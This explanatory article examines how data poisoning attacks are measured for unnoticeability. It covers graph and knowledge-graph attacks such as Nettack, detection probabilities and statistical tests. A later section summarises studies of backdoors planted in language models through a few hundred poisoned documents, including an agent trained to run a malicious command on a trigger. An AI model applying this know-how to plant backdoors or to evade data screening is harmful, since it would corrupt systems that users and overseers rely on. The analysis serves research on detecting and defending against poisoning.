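# Unnoticeability in data poisoning attacks: formal measures beyond the number of edits

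## Data poisoning and the perturbation budget

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, deletes or alters some of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In evasion, the other main family of attacks, the attacker changes only the input to a model that has already been trained. Spam filters have suffered both. A spammer can evade a filter by misspelling a telltale word to get one message through, or poison it by sending junk full of ordinary words, so that a filter later trained on that junk blocks legitimate mail. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates the first evasion attacks on learned spam filters to 2004 and the earliest poisoning attacks to 2006–2010. It also counts Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real case of poisoning. Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, and Microsoft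 shut it down after 16 hours of increasingly offensive replies.

An attacker who poisons data usually wants the changes to go unnoticed, since a victim who spots them can remove the bad data and retrain. Most research represents this goal with a perturbation budget, a cap on the number or share of edits the attacker may make. The budget is easy to state and enforce in an experiment, but its relation to whether a victim would notice the edits is less obvious.

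### Graphs and knowledge graphs

Much of the research on stealth concerns graphs, which consist of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a citation graph, for example, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. A table A records the edges, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 where they do not, and a table X records each node's features, such as the words in a paper.

In node classification, a model sees the whole graph and the labels of a few nodes, and predicts the labels of the rest, such as the topic of each paper in a citation graph. Graph neural networks do this by repeatedly mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours, so after two rounds a prediction also depends on the neighbours of neighbours. The mixing helps because of homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to have similar features or labels. But it also means that an attacker can change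 the prediction for one node by editing another. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) exploit this in Nettack, the attack they introduce in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. They also point out that these models usually train on the same graph they make predictions on, so altering the graph normally alters the training data too.

Link prediction is the task of guessing which edges are missing from a graph. It is the standard task on knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Albert Einstein, Profession, Scientist). An embedding model assigns a vector (a list of numbers) to every entity and relation, and scores a triple by how well its vectors fit together. In TransE, one of the oldest such models, the head's vector plus the relation's vector should be close to the tail's vector, and the score falls as the distance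 between them grows. To answer a query like "which film did James Cameron direct?", the model scores every entity as a possible tail and ranks them. Hits@10, a common measure of quality, is the share of test facts for which the right entity ranks in the top ten.

### Integrity and availability

An integrity attack causes chosen errors while the model otherwise works normally. *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) studied one on knowledge graphs. The attacker picks a single target fact that is absent from the training data and tries to make the trained model score it as less plausible (or more), by adding or deleting at most M facts. To lower the score, the method calculates which direction the vector of one of the target's entities would have to move, estimates how far each possible edit would move it that way, and makes the M edits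 with the highest estimates. If a shop uses such vectors in its recommendations, for example, a seller might attack the model to link a product to more customers. *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) lowered the target's score indirectly, by adding facts that raised the scores of decoys.

An availability attack lowers performance overall. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, assumed an attacker who knows neither the test facts nor the model. Their method learns logical rules from the graph (for example, someone born in a city that lies in a country was born in that country) and deletes the facts tied to the most reliable rules. On WN18RR, a graph of relations between English words with 86,835 training facts, deleting a tenth of the facts this way cut the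 Hits@10 of one rule-based model from 52.5% to 36.3%, compared with 46.6% when the same number were deleted at random. On FB15k-237, a larger graph of general knowledge, the same attack cut TransE's Hits@10 from 48.2% to 44.8%, barely lower than the 45.4% from random deletion. So the harm is hard to predict from a budget of one tenth alone, because it also depends on which facts the attacker deletes, the graph, and the model the victim trains.

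A victim who tests the model on clean data will see the damage from a successful availability attack, however hard the edits were to notice, but an integrity attack can go undetected in the same test.

### The attack as a two-level problem

Write D for the clean dataset and D̂ for the altered one. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, and let L(θ; D̂) be the training loss, which measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits the data D̂. The victim looks for the parameters with the lowest loss; call them θ⋆. Let J(θ⋆) be the attacker's gain, read off the trained model, and let d(D, D̂) be the number of edits that turn D into D̂. The attacker's problem is then:

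> maximise J(θ⋆) over the choice of D̂,
>
> subject to θ⋆ = argmin L(θ; D̂) over θ,
>
> and d(D, D̂) ≤ Δ.

The second line is the victim's training, which is a constraint in the attacker's problem, so the literature calls the problem two-level or bilevel. The attacker can change θ⋆ only indirectly, by choosing data that the victim then trains on. In evasion, there is no second line because θ⋆ is already fixed.

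The choice of J determines the type of attack. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), defines J for availability attacks as the model's error on clean examples held back from training. For integrity attacks, the attacker instead minimises the sum of the model's error on ordinary held-back examples, so that the model keeps working, and its error on the target examples, measured against the labels the attacker wants them to get. In Nettack, J is the log-probability of a single node's most likely wrong class minus that of its original class, so a positive value means that the attack has succeeded. Nettack's count d is the number of binary entries that differ between the old and new tables of edges and features, with each edge counted once.

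Solving the problem exactly is rarely practical, since each candidate D̂ requires retraining the model. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes alternating between training the model until the loss settles and using the trained model to improve the poisoned data. Other methods replace the training step with the conditions that hold at its optimum or, as Zhang and colleagues did, estimate each edit's effect from a model trained on the clean data.

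Nothing in this set-up requires the last line to be a count. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, keep the budget and add a further constraint:

> U(D̂ | D) ≤ δ.

Here U is a noticeability measure, a function that gives a higher number the more conspicuous D̂ is as an altered version of D, and δ is the highest number that the attacker will accept. A budget is the special case in which U counts edits and δ equals Δ. Other choices of U might compare statistics of the two datasets, or score how plausible each edit looks. (Notation varies from paper to paper. Cinà and colleagues use Δ for the whole set of permitted changes, and Zhao and colleagues use δ for the number of edits.)

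### From pixels to edits

The modern perturbation budget comes from evasion attacks on images, where an attacker can change each pixel value by as little as the file format allows. The usual constraint is d(x, x′) ≤ d_max, where x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, d is a distance between them and d_max is the budget. Common distances are the largest change to any single pixel and the square root of the summed squared changes. Limiting either one tends to spread faint changes across the whole picture. Limiting the sum of the absolute changes instead tends to concentrate them in a few pixels, which then show up as specks.

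These distances came to stand for visual similarity more or less by accident. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, so around 2014 they searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a picture. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible. From then on, a small distance could be taken to mean that two pictures look the same, and anyone could check this by looking. Biggio and Roli checked it with the vision system of a humanoid robot, which they led to mistake a laundry detergent for a cup. The noise became barely visible only once the distance passed roughly 150 to 200, a figure that depends on the size of the picture.

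A poisoning attacker alters a collection of images rather than a single one, so the perturbation budget has two parts: the share of images the attacker alters and the size of the change to each. Some of the attacks in the survey by Cinà and colleagues change a few images heavily, while others change most of the training set by imperceptible amounts.

In a graph or a set of facts, the budget can't limit the size of each change, because a change is all or nothing. An edge is either present or absent, the triple (Zoe Saldana, bornIn, USA) is either in the dataset or not, and a patient's record lists one blood group or another. Zügner and colleagues give two reasons why the image approach does not carry over to graphs: nobody can change a graph by an infinitesimal amount, and nobody can judge a large graph by eye. Attack algorithms can still use intermediate values during the search. *Data Poisoning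 attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) treats edges as weights between 0 and 1 to search in small steps, but has to turn the weights back into whole edges at the end. The budget therefore became a count of changes.

The pixel limit rested on an observation about human eyesight that anyone could repeat. The limit on graph edits copied the form of this constraint, d ≤ Δ, without any comparable observation that people or programs fail to notice, say, twenty new edges. Counting changes was better justified in the earlier attacks on spam filters, which limited the number of changed words so that the message stayed readable to its reader.

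### Effort and stealth

A budget can serve to limit the attacker's effort or to keep the attack unnoticed, and papers do not always specify which purpose is meant. Effort is limited in practice because fake accounts cost money, and each contributor to a dataset gathered from thousands of people supplies only a small part of it. Cinà and colleagues therefore object to attacks that alter a large fraction of the training set, even imperceptibly, because in many applications an attacker could not realistically control that much data. A limit on effort also keeps the problem from being trivial, since an attacker who could replace all the data could teach the model anything. Zügner and colleagues introduce their budget Δ for this reason, to stop the attacker from modifying the graph completely. They discuss stealth afterwards, under a separate heading, and argue there that the budget alone might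 not be enough to ensure it.

The number of edits is a sensible measure of an attacker's effort. Biggio and Roli recommend raising this budget step by step and plotting how the model's performance falls. They call it a misconception that an attack must change as little as possible, because a security test should show the worst that an attacker can do within each budget. Zhao and colleagues follow this practice with budgets from 5% to 25% of all facts. The largest budget allows about 68,000 edits on FB15k-237, which is reasonable for testing how performance falls but would be hard to defend as unnoticeable.

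The number of edits is also used as a measure of stealth, but this use needs a justification that papers seldom give. Zhang and colleagues in effect concede this. Their direct attack edits facts about the entities in the target, and they worry that a simple check of the data would catch it. Their indirect attack is also allowed M edits but makes them to facts several steps away in the graph, and they present it as stealthier. The difference in stealth therefore comes from where the edits fall, which M does not record. The general form of the problem can separate the two uses of the budget, with Δ limiting the attacker's resources and δ limiting how noticeable the attack can be.

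### The observer

An attack is unnoticeable only relative to an observer, a person or program that tries to tell whether anyone has altered the data. A claim of stealth means little unless it specifies who the observer is, what reference data the observer has, and how much computing power the observer can use.

The observer a poisoning attack must escape varies. It may be a person checking that each training image has the right label, whom "clean-label" attacks try to get past by leaving the labels correct and changing the images only slightly. It may also be a program that filters outliers, or a customer who has paid another firm to do the training. In the last case, as Cinà and colleagues describe it, the customer never learns what data the firm actually used and can only test whether the delivered model is accurate, so the number of edits is irrelevant to the customer.

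Whether an alteration is noticeable depends on what the observer can compare the data with. The expression U(D̂ | D) takes the original dataset D as an input, but it makes more sense as a model of an observer who knows some properties of D, such as how many edges its nodes tended to have. An observer with a trusted copy of D could find even a single edit by comparing the two files line by line. According to Cinà and colleagues, a defender may have the (possibly poisoned) training data, a separate clean validation set, control over training, and access to the model's parameters. Different defences need different items from this list, and some also need other information. *De-Pois* (2021), which proposes its own defence, notes that an earlier one called TRIM relies on knowing in advance what share of the samples is poisoned.

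Computing power limits how much of this the observer can use. Zhang and colleagues' case for the indirect attack rests largely on that limit. Someone who queries a fact in a huge knowledge graph can at best check the facts about the two entities in the query. To catch edits further away, they would have to check outwards from those entities, and the work grows exponentially with the number of steps. If every entity had ten neighbours, three steps would already mean about a thousand entities. This is a fair argument about a user who starts checking at the moment of the query, but it is much weaker for the graph's maintainer, who can screen each new fact once, as it arrives. Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a defender with an oracle that finds the anomalous facts could not tell which fact the attacker was targeting, a problem that more computing power would not solve. But a maintainer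 who has found the bad facts can delete them without knowing the target.

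## Why the number of edits does not measure noticeability

Using a perturbation budget to represent stealth means assuming that ten edits are less likely to be noticed than twenty. This would be true if the observer were equally likely to catch each edit, and if catching one did not change the chance of catching another. Papers rarely state these conditions, and when they don't hold, fewer edits are not necessarily harder to notice.

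### The chance of detection

Let qᵢ be the probability that the observer catches edit i, so that the edit escapes with probability 1 − qᵢ. If detections are independent, the probability that every edit escapes is the product of these terms. The observer therefore catches at least one edit with probability

> P = 1 − ∏(1 − qᵢ).

If two edits each have an independent 50% chance of detection, the probability P that at least one is detected is 1 − 0.5², or 75%. For twenty edits with a 1% chance each, P is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A limit of ten edits would rule out the second attack but not the first, even though the second is much less likely to be detected.

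If all the qᵢ equal the same q, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which rises with the number of edits n, and a count ranks attacks correctly. Otherwise it goes wrong somewhere. To see why, give each edit the weight wᵢ = −ln(1 − qᵢ). Then P = 1 − exp(−∑wᵢ), so the riskier attack is the one with the larger total weight, and a count is the special case in which all the weights are equal. Even a small difference in weight can reverse a ranking if there are enough edits. Nine edits at 10% each give a 61.3% chance of detection, for example, while ten edits at 9% give 61.1%. Nobody would care about a fifth of a percentage point, but real edits differ by far more than this. (Budgets based on exposure risk, a score for how likely one edit is to be caught, replace the equal weights with unequal ones.)

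The formula does support the weaker claim that removing an edit from a given attack can never raise P. An attacker therefore has a reason to drop edits that don't make the attack more effective. But the claim doesn't help compare two attacks that consist of different edits.

Independence is often unrealistic too. Suppose all twenty of the 1% edits come from one fake account, and the observer either discovers the account and catches every edit or misses them all. The chance of detection is then 1%, not 18%. For fixed qᵢ, P lies between the largest qᵢ and their sum, here 1% and 20%. But the presence of other edits can change the qᵢ. A maintainer might overlook one new fact about a minor politician but look closely at twenty that arrive in an afternoon. Edits can also hide one another. An observer who checks only the total number of edges in a graph will notice a deleted edge unless the attacker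 adds one elsewhere. In that case two edits are less noticeable than one, so even the weaker claim fails.

Noticeability also depends on how many catches the observer needs before suspecting an attack. Large datasets contain honest mistakes, so a maintainer who finds one false fact may simply correct it. If suspicion takes two catches, the pair of 50% edits raises it with a probability of 25%, and the twenty 1% edits with a probability of about 1.7%. The larger attack is then about fifteen times less likely to raise suspicion, compared with about four times when one catch is enough.

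### Two false facts about Paris

Suppose an attacker adds one fact to a knowledge graph, either (Paris, capital of, Norway) or (Paris, twinned with, Oslo). Both are false, and each uses one edit of the budget. Most readers would spot the false capital at once. A program that allows each country only one capital would also catch it if the graph already lists Oslo as Norway's capital. No similar rule covers twin towns, since a city can have many. Few readers know that Paris is twinned only with Rome, so most would have to look it up.

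But a program that checks only whether the entities are of the right type would pass both facts, because Paris is a city and Norway is a country. So q depends on the observer as well as on the edit, while the count is 1 in every case. (With images and text, a single edit can even change which label is correct, and that still counts as one edit.)

Additions and deletions also differ in how noticeable they are. Anyone can inspect an added fact in the dataset, but an observer without a reference copy may mistake a deletion for ordinary incompleteness. Four deletions are therefore not necessarily half as noticeable as eight additions, and a fair comparison of budgets treats additions and deletions separately.

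### More edits for a stealthier attack

The early attacks on knowledge graphs by Zhang and colleagues showed the problem. Their indirect attack edits facts away from the target and relies on training to carry the effect back to it. Only a small part of the effect reaches the target, so this attack was allowed more edits than the direct one. The table gives the number of edits per target and TransE's Hits@10 on 100 target facts after each attack (a lower Hits@10 means a stronger attack). FB15K is a graph of general knowledge, and WN18 is a graph of relations between English words.

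| Attack | FB15K: edits | FB15K: Hits@10 | WN18: edits | WN18: Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49% | 0 | 70% |
| Direct additions | 8 | 42% | 6 | 53% |
| Indirect additions | 60 | 47% | 20 | 67% |
| Direct deletions | 4 | 37% | 1 | 26% |
| Indirect deletions | 20 | 44% | 5 | 68% |

On FB15K, the indirect attack made 7.5 times as many additions as the direct attack and five times as many deletions, but did less damage. Judged by the number of edits, it should be much more noticeable. Zhang and colleagues present it as the stealthier attack, though they also call the direct attack's budgets low enough to make that attack unnoticeable. They did not test whether either attack could be detected.

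By this formula, their claim about stealth holds only if the observer is much less likely to catch each indirect addition than each direct one. If the observer catches each direct addition with a probability of 10%, eight of them give a 57% chance of detection. Sixty indirect additions are safer only if the observer catches each with a probability below about 1.4%, a seventh as high. That is plausible for a user who checks only the two entities in a query, but much less so for a maintainer who screens every new fact.

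The argument that distant edits take a lot of checking to find is also weak in these experiments, because Zhang and colleagues set the distance to a single step. If the two entities in the query have ten neighbours each, the user needs to check only about twenty more entities. The budget also applies to each target separately, but the edits for all targets went into the dataset at the same time. On FB15K, a budget of sixty indirect additions per target could mean as many as 6,000 for 100 targets, and a maintainer would see that total.

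### A small share of the data

Some work still assumes that a small budget ensures stealth. *When Confidence Turns Against You* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues) describes an untargeted (availability) attack on knowledge graphs that alters 2%, 4% or 6% of the training facts. It assumes a limited budget so that the attack will be hard for fact-checking or noise-detection systems to catch. The paper defines "noticeable" as a drop in performance above a chosen threshold, and its experiments measure this drop but do not test detection.

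The edits might not escape detection. The attack alters a fact by replacing its head, relation or tail with a random one from the same graph, which could easily turn (Paris, capital of, France) into (Paris, capital of, photosynthesis). Memariani and colleagues describe the altered facts as well-formed but mismatched in meaning. A simple check of entity types would catch many of them.

The other reason is that a small share can be a large number. A budget of 2% of the training facts allows 104 edits in UMLS, a small medical graph, but 5,442 in FB15k-237. If an observer had only a 0.1% chance of catching each edit, the chance of catching at least one would be about 10% in UMLS and over 99% in FB15k-237, even though both attacks use the same percentage budget.

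### A share or a number?

Researchers studying training data poisoning in language models have also tended to state budgets as shares of the data. A typical figure is 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of text, they also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice as much text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to plant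 a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50.

A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. These 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. So the poisoned share fell by a factor of more than twenty while the attack remained about as effective. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training an existing model to add a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They also found it when they fine-tuned a chat model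 to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In that experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

One explanation they suggest is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution by clean text. It may also help that clean text rarely contains the trigger, so it does little to teach the model a different response.

The figure of 250 documents comes from experiments with simple behaviours, though. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant, and they found that further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which a model that operates a computer had to run a particular malicious command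 whenever a trigger appeared, even after ordinary post-training on clean data. Poisoning with 250 documents had no effect on models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. With 50,000 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the models produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts respectively.

Each of these figures comes from a single run, and results varied widely: with more poison, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model gave success rates from 3.8% to 20.0%. The experiment therefore does not show that the number of poisoned documents must grow with the amount of training text. It still shows that 250 documents are not enough for some backdoors, and that the number needed depends on the behaviour and on later training.

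Hu and colleagues also compared two attacks that each poisoned 0.1% of the training text. In one, the poisoned documents imitated chat transcripts in which the assistant responds to the trigger with the command. In the other, they stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 3.2% of prompts after training on the transcripts and on 92.7% after training on the prose. Hu and colleagues argue that prose is also harder to filter out because it lacks the recognisable format of a transcript, but they did not test this with a filter. If they are right, the prose attack is both more harmful and less noticeable than the transcript attack, even though the two are the same size.

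For some other kinds of harm, the share of corrupt text is the more natural unit. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much a language model's performance on clean text suffers when a share ε of its training text is corrupt. In their theory, the model minimises a weighted average of the loss on clean text (weight 1 − ε) and the loss on corrupt text (weight ε), so the total amount of text does not appear. If both losses are smooth, the damage grows with ε², so doubling the share quadruples it. In practice, they found that the relative rise in perplexity roughly followed C·εᵃ, where a was not a whole number and varied with model size and training length.

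Attacks that shift a model's opinions may also have a larger effect when more of the training data is poisoned. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text in public discussions to favour one of two entities, and measured how often the trained model preferred that entity. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the tokens raised this rate by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. Larger models shifted by roughly the same amount at the same share of poisoned tokens, but lost more of the shift in later fine-tuning.

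All of these experiments measure how much poison an attack needs, and none includes an observer. Whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters for noticeability depends on how the observer searches. The share matters if the observer reads a random sample. For example, if clean documents are about as long as the 250 poisoned ones in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model's standard training set has about 7 million documents and the largest model's about 155 million. An observer who reads 10,000 documents at random then has about a 30% chance of coming across a poisoned one in the smaller set and a 1.6% chance in the larger.

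An observer might instead run a program over every document. If the program catches each poisoned document with a probability of 1%, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one in either set, so the number of edits matters. But if it also wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, it will produce about 7,000 false alarms in the smaller set and 155,000 in the larger. Someone has to sort through these to find the poison, so the size of the dataset matters too. It is therefore best to report both the number of edits and the size of the dataset.

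### Where counts are useful

Counts make it possible to compare attacks. If two attacks make the same number of the same kind of edit to the same dataset, any difference in damage must come from which edits they choose. Memariani and colleagues use the budget this way. On KINSHIP, a small graph of family ties, altering 2% of the facts at random lowered one model's average ranking score by 3.2%. When they used the model's own scores to choose which facts to alter, the drop was 10.5%. (The comparison is somewhat generous to their method, because they sorted the facts into ten groups by score, attacked each group in turn, and reported the largest average drop.)

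Limiting the count also limits the attacker's effort to an amount people can judge. One determined person could write 250 documents, while a budget of 0.1% of the largest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiments would allow about 155,000.

The smallest number of edits that changes a prediction is also a reasonable measure of how robust the prediction is. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* that, for most nodes in a graph, a fixed budget is either too small to change the prediction or larger than necessary. Their method, MiBTack, searches for the fewest edge changes that make a model misclassify a given node. It repeatedly looks for the best attack within the current budget, then lowers the budget if the attack succeeds or raises it if the attack fails.

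On Cora, a citation graph, MiBTack made a standard graph neural network misclassify all 250 target nodes with 330 edge changes, or 1.3 per node. The best rival method needed 357. On Polblogs, a much denser graph, MiBTack needed 1,961 changes, or 7.8 per node. These were evasion attacks. MiBTack also worked as a poisoning attack, with the models retrained on the altered graph, but it needed more edge changes because it had to push each prediction further past the point of error.

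In experiments by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, the attack with fewer edits was easier to filter out, although they treat a smaller total as a sign that an attack is less visible. They tested their attack on a model that discards edges between nodes with too few features in common. On Cora, this filter raised the model's accuracy on the target nodes from zero to around 70%. When they restricted the search to edges that the filter would keep, accuracy fell sharply again, though the attack needed slightly more edits.

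The number of edits is the right measure for a certified defence, which guarantees that no attack below a certain size can change a prediction. In Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation, for example, the defender divides the training records into groups by a rule that depends only on the record itself, trains one model on each group, and lets the models vote. Adding or deleting a record affects only one group, and therefore at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two, so adding or deleting 20 records cannot overturn a lead of 41 votes. Replacing a record counts as one deletion and one addition. The guarantee holds whatever the 20 records contain, so it doesn't depend on whether an observer would notice them.

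## Preserving the statistics of the dataset

Instead of capping the number of edits, a researcher can require that an attack leave certain summary statistics of the dataset nearly unchanged. Let s(D) be a list of such statistics, which may include single numbers, like the number of edges, or whole distributions, like the number of edges at each node. The noticeability measure is then the distance m between the old and new values:

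> U(D̂ | D) = m(s(D), s(D̂)).

An attack counts as unnoticeable if this distance is at most δ. The definition fits an observer who has no copy of the original data but knows, for example, that most papers in a citation graph have a few citations and a handful have hundreds. The limit can rule out a single strange edit and still allow many edits whose effects on the statistics cancel out, so which attacks count as unnoticeable depends heavily on the statistics chosen.

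### The degree test in Nettack

Zügner and colleagues wanted the altered graph to look realistic even when the attacker needs a large budget. Nettack therefore also has to pass two tests at every step, one on the graph's edges and one on the nodes' features.

The test on edges looks at degrees. The degree of a node is its number of edges, and in many real graphs the share of nodes with degree x falls roughly as x^−α, a pattern known as a power law. With α = 2, for instance, nodes of degree 20 are a quarter as common as nodes of degree 10. Nettack estimates the exponent from the n nodes whose degree dᵢ is at least some minimum d_min:

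> α ≈ 1 + n / ∑ ln(dᵢ / (d_min − ½)).

It does this for the original graph, for the altered graph, and for the two lists of degrees combined. It then calculates the log-likelihood l of each list, which measures how well the fitted power law explains the degrees, and compares them:

> Λ = 2·[l(original) + l(altered)] − 2·l(combined).

If one exponent fits both lists about as well as two separate exponents do, Λ is close to zero. Nettack accepts an edge change only if Λ stays below about 0.004.

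The formula that Zügner and colleagues print for l contains a mistake. It reads n ln α + nα ln d_min + (α + 1) ∑ ln dᵢ, which grows without limit as α grows, whereas a likelihood should peak at the best-fitting exponent. A power law that starts at d_min − ½ has the density (α − 1)(d_min − ½)^(α−1) x^−α. Taking logarithms and adding up over the nodes gives:

> l = n ln(α − 1) + n(α − 1) ln(d_min − ½) − α ∑ ln dᵢ.

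The α that maximises this expression is the estimate above, so the two formulas are consistent. The printed version has a plus sign where the last term needs a minus, uses α where it should use α − 1, and uses d_min in place of d_min − ½. When the fitted exponent is 2 and the change is small, the printed formula makes Λ about three times too large if d_min is 2. If d_min is 1, it makes Λ negative, so every small change would pass.

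With the corrected formula, most of the terms in Λ cancel. Let a be the average of ln(dᵢ / (d_min − ½)) in the original graph and â the same average in the altered one. If both graphs have n nodes above the minimum degree, then:

> Λ = 4n · ln[ ½(a + â) / √(a·â) ].

So for a given n, the test depends only on each graph's average log degree. If that average shifts by a small proportion ε, Λ is roughly nε²/2.

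Suppose a graph has 2,000 such nodes and an exponent of 2, which makes a equal to 1. Adding an edge between a node of degree 3 and a node of degree 4 raises the sum of the log degrees by ln(4/3) + ln(5/4), or about 0.51, and Λ becomes about 0.000065. Because Λ grows with the square of the shift, seven such edges between different pairs of nodes would pass the test and eight would fail. But the attacker can delete edges elsewhere to bring the average log degree back down, and then add more.

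### The threshold of 0.004

Statisticians usually conclude that two samples come from different distributions only if a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. For Λ, this convention gives a threshold of 3.84, which would allow about 250 of the edges in the example. Zügner and colleagues argue that a person looking for tampering would be much more suspicious and worry more about missing an attack than about false alarms. They cannot easily calculate the chance of a miss, but it generally falls as the chance of a false alarm rises. So they set the false-alarm rate at 95%, which lowers the threshold to about 0.004.

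These percentages are based on the assumption that the two graphs are independent samples from the same power law. But the altered graph is a copy of the original with a few edges changed, so the two lists of degrees are nearly identical. If the attacker changes nothing, Λ is exactly zero and the false-alarm rate is 0%, not 95%. The threshold therefore limits how much the degrees may change, and with 2,000 nodes the average log degree may shift by at most 0.2%. It does not measure an observer's chance of catching the attack.

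Because the tolerance comes from a significance test, it also depends on the size of the graph in a way that has little to do with stealth. With two million nodes instead of 2,000, the test would allow about 250 of the edges in the example instead of seven, which is about 35 times as many edits for a thousand times as many nodes.

To get a meaningful error rate, the observer would need to know how much the average shifts between unpoisoned versions of the same graph, such as last month's and this month's. If it normally moves by 1% a month, an alarm threshold of 0.2% would be crossed almost every month. If it normally moves by 0.01%, an attack that shifted it by just under 0.2% would stand out.

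Still, 0.004 is a strict limit by the usual standards, and it did little to stop the attack. Zügner and colleagues allowed Nettack a number of edits equal to the target's degree plus two, applied both tests, and retrained the model on the altered graph. On Cora-ML, a citation graph with 2,810 papers, the share of target nodes that a standard graph neural network classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%. Without the tests, Λ kept rising as the edits accumulated, so the limit did restrict which edges Nettack could choose.

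The attack survives partly because an average over the whole graph dilutes a local change. A target with three neighbours may receive five new edges, which more than doubles its neighbourhood. If the nodes at the other ends have degree 4, Λ in the 2,000-node example is still only about 0.001. But an observer who looked up the target paper would see a very different list of citations.

### Comparing whole distributions

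The average log degree can also stay the same when the degree distribution changes completely. Suppose half the nodes in one graph have degree 2 and half have degree 8, while every node in another graph has degree 4. The average log degrees are equal because 2 × 8 = 4 × 4, so Λ is zero, even though a bar chart of the degrees would distinguish the graphs.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test avoids this problem. For every value k, it takes the share of nodes with degree k or less in each graph, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

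> KS = max over k of |F(k) − F̂(k)|.

In the example, half the nodes in the first graph have degree 2 or less, compared with none in the second, so the statistic is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For two samples of 1,000 nodes, the usual 5% threshold is about 0.06. The test doesn't assume a power law, and it works for any quantity that has a value at each node.

However, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's usual threshold is too lenient for this purpose. Changing one edge alters the degrees of two nodes by one, so it can move F̂(k) by at most 2/N in a graph of N nodes. For Cora-ML, the 5% threshold is about 0.036, so no attack that changes 50 or fewer edges can exceed it. The test also assumes independent samples, so here too the observer would have to base the limit on how much unpoisoned versions of the graph differ.

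### Which words appear together

In Cora-ML, a node's features record which words appear in the paper's abstract. Zügner and colleagues point out that preserving how often each word occurs would miss an obvious kind of tampering, because an attacker could put two words that have never appeared together into the same abstract while barely changing the frequency of either. A full statistical model of which words occur together would be intractable, so Nettack applies a fixed rule.

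The attacker may always delete a word, since a deletion creates no new combination of words. To decide which words the attacker may add, Nettack gives each word j that was originally in the paper a weight of 1/dⱼ, where dⱼ is the number of other words that j appears with in the dataset. Specialised words therefore weigh more than common ones. The attacker may add a word if it appears in the dataset with original words that carry more than half of the paper's total weight.

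Suppose a paper contains "Bayesian", "inference" and "method", which have appeared with 4, 5 and 100 other words respectively. Their weights are 0.25, 0.2 and 0.01, so a new word must score more than 0.23 to pass. A word that has appeared with "Bayesian" and "method" scores 0.26 and passes. One that has appeared with "inference" and "method" scores 0.21 and fails, as does one that has appeared only with "method", which scores 0.01.

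The rule changed which words the attack used. Without it, the words Nettack most often changed in papers on neural networks included "david", which had never occurred in that class, and "efforts", which had occurred twice. With it, they included "probabilistic", "probability" and "bayesian", which had occurred 25, 38 and 28 times. Zügner and colleagues consider words like "david" easy to notice. This is plausible, but they did not test it by asking readers to find the altered papers.

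The rule compares each new word with the paper's original words but not with the other new words. An attacker can therefore add two words that both pass but have never appeared together, which is the combination the rule was meant to prevent. The rule also doesn't account for how often words have appeared together, so one earlier appearance counts as much as a thousand.

### Homophily

Neither of Nettack's tests considers whether connected nodes resemble each other. An attacker could connect a medical paper to a linguistics paper without making either one's degree or words unusual. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, therefore proposed preserving homophily. An attacker usually doesn't know all the labels, so they define homophily by features:

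> h_u = cos(X_u, r_u), where r_u = ∑ X_j / √(d_j·d_u).

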